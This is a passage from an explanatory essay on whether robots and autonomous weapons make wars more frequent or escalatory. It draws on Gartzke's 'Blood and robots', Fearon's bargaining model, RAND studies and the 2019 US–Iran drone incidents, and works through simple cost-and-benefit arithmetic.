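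Low casualties can make it legally easier for a president to fight without Congress's approval. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay attributes American caution about war partly to legal requirements, since only Congress can declare war. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without approval. It argued this partly on the grounds that there were no American ground troops or casualties, and no serious threat of any. The campaign used crewed aircraft as well as drones, so the argument depended on the safety of the Americans involved. Automation extends that safety to more kinds of fighting.

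Public opinion is another political constraint on the use of force. In a 2015 monograph for the US Army War College, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to study whether drones affect support for using force. Such experiments can isolate a weapon's effect on opinion because respondents can read about the same mission carried out by different forces. They measure political support but can't establish whether a leader with that support would go to war, and the respondents don't have to pay for the war.

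### What robots fail to prove

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) predicts that automation will make conflict more frequent but less decisive. Conflict would be more frequent because fighting would cost less, and less decisive because less costly fighting provides less information.

A government that risks its soldiers' lives shows that it cares about the outcome. Suppose that convincing a rival of its determination is worth 20 points to any government. A determined government loses 15 points by sending troops, and a half-hearted one loses 25 because it minds the casualties more. Only the determined government sends them, so the rival learns that it is determined. If either government loses only 5 points by sending robots, both will send them and the rival can't tell which is determined. Robots can still demonstrate military capability, but sending them is weak evidence of what the sender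 would sacrifice.

Gartzke illustrates the opposite case with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, in which two planets fight by computer simulation and the citizens counted as dead walk into disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each side could bear, but not whose weapons worked. Gartzke doubts that this arrangement could last, because each side would have a strong incentive to cheat.

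When only one side has robots, he expects the weaker side to avoid decisive battles and try to outlast the stronger one. The stronger side can keep fighting at little risk to its own people but has trouble proving that it will. The result is a long, low-level conflict. He regards American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen as early examples.

His most worrying prediction is that armies will attack civilians more. If soldiers are far from the front and machines do the fighting, an enemy that wants to cause painful losses has to attack people elsewhere. The harm would then shift to civilians without shrinking. He also thinks automation could reverse some trends that have made wars over territory less common.

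*Blood and robots* offers theory and historical examples but no dataset that tests these claims. The war in Ukraine doesn't clearly support the prediction about civilians. UN monitors found that 2025 was the deadliest year for them since 2022, but the war has also killed enormous numbers of soldiers on both sides, so a lack of soldiers to hurt can't be why Russia attacks cities. The evidence that wars will last longer is slightly stronger. The main bombing campaign against Iran ended in 38 days, and the Pentagon was still paying for operations seven months later, although that could have happened with crewed aircraft too.

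Gartzke is mostly concerned with casualties. He accepts that destroyed machines and factories hurt a country, but argues that rich societies put an especially high value on lives. An expensive robot that saved lives would therefore fit his theory better than a cheap missile that still needed a crew near the front.

### When someone shoots down a drone

Replacing people with machines may make governments more willing to take risks but calmer when something goes wrong. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who has studied drone shootdowns with war games, argues that losing a drone creates less demand for retaliation because nobody has died. He also thinks drones can prevent some conflicts by collecting intelligence, which would reduce the uncertainty that leads to war in Fearon's model.

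Two events in 2019 fit the argument about retaliation. In June Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth well over $100 million. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Within about a week the United States had bombed an Iran-backed militia and killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Protesters also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad between those two strikes, so the contractor's death does not fully explain the American response. Still, the size of the financial loss had very little to do with how the United States responded.

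Whether drones make crises safer overall depends on how much more often governments use them than crewed aircraft. Suppose an air force flies ten risky missions a year with crewed aircraft, loses one aircraft in ten, and escalates after 30 percent of its losses. It will escalate an average of 0.3 times a year. If it instead flies 30 missions with drones, loses the same share, and escalates after only 10 percent of losses, the average is still 0.3. Because the chance of escalation after each loss is a third of what it was, drones reduce escalation in this example only if the number of missions less than triples.

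The argument also depends on someone having time to decide how to respond. In RAND's 2020 war game, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, so a government that let machines respond automatically could escalate even with no crew deaths to avenge.

### RAND's model of a war over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, deals with financial cost more directly. It uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving a government's prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would slightly increase a US rival's incentive to use force against the third country.

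In Fearon's model, a better chance of winning does not by itself make war more likely. If both sides know that A's chance has risen from 60 to 75 percent, the range of splits they would both accept moves 15 points in A's favour, and the risk of war stays the same. The risk rises if B doesn't believe that A's chance has improved, or if the change comes so fast that B attacks first. When the prize is a third country's territory, that country may also refuse to be part of a deal between the two larger powers.

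The dissertation advises the United States to use technology to improve its chances in war and to lower its mobilisation costs, rather than the economic costs of fighting, so that its commitment to defend others is more credible. Suppose that defending an ally is worth 18 to the United States on average, mobilising costs 10 and fighting costs 12. The total cost would be 22, so the United States would not intervene, and an aggressor could work that out. If mobilising cost only 5, the total would be 17, so the United States would intervene, and the aggressor might never attack.

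Cutting the cost of fighting by 5 would have the same effect in this arithmetic. One plausible reason to prefer cheaper mobilisation is that it would help the United States more than the aggressor. The United States has to move its forces across an ocean to reach most likely battlefields, while the aggressor is often a neighbouring country. Technology that makes the fighting itself cheaper would also help an aggressor that could copy it.

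This is in some tension with Gartzke's argument. Mobilising troops is one of Fearon's examples of a signal that rivals believe because it is expensive, so cheaper mobilisation is a weaker signal. But mobilisation also puts forces in place to fight. If a thousand American drones are already based on an ally's territory, a rival may not care much whether they prove America's determination.

The RAND dissertation's evidence on public opinion comes from Russia, where robotic technology had no significant effect on public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts somewhat against the idea that robots make war popular, but the research covers only one country and is at least three years old, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. The Russian government may also care less about public opinion than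 an elected one would. Because the survey measured political support, it leaves open the dissertation's separate claim that a lower economic cost gives a government more reason to fight.

### Major wars and smaller ones

Other RAND researchers are more optimistic. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which RAND summarised in 2025, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak consider six ways AI could lead to war. One is that AI could reduce casualties and the material costs of fighting. The others are shifts in the balance of power, preventive attacks, social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, accidents, and bad advice from AI systems. The researchers judge that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, and they expect AI, if anything, to make international relations slightly more stable.

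Their reasons are that leaders usually try to contain crises, that nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and that institutions and human oversight add protection. They base this judgment on theory and history, and do not measure how much AI lowers either kind of cost. Their point about human oversight also looks weaker after a year in which the Pentagon set up a board to remove barriers to AI.

The argument about nuclear weapons is stronger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even AI that could match people across most kinds of work would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver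 them.

In terms of his older model, nuclear weapons make the cost of war so high that savings on drones make little difference. Suppose a war over a prize worth 100 has a 1 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, in which each side would lose 10,000. That risk adds 100 to each side's expected cost. Reducing the cost of conventional fighting from 20 to 10 lowers the total from 120 to 110, which is still more than the prize is worth.

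By the same reasoning, countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have little protection. Gartzke's prediction and RAND's can therefore both be right if small conflicts become more common but wars between major powers do not. The model gives most reason for concern about Gartzke's one-sided conflicts, because a powerful attacker gets most of the savings and the target can do little to raise the attacker's cost.

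Leaders' beliefs about these costs may matter more than the costs themselves. Mueller similarly argues in the same 2025 collection that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI will affect stability whether or not those beliefs are correct. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns that governments that use unmanned weapons to justify cutting troops risk unrealistic strategies in peacetime and "sticker shock" when they discover what war costs.

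In the earlier example, suppose A makes that mistake and thinks a war with B would cost it nothing, when it would really cost 20. A demands 90, accepts an even chance of war and expects to get 75 on average. It actually gets 65 on average, which is 5 less than it would have got by making the safe demand and avoiding war.
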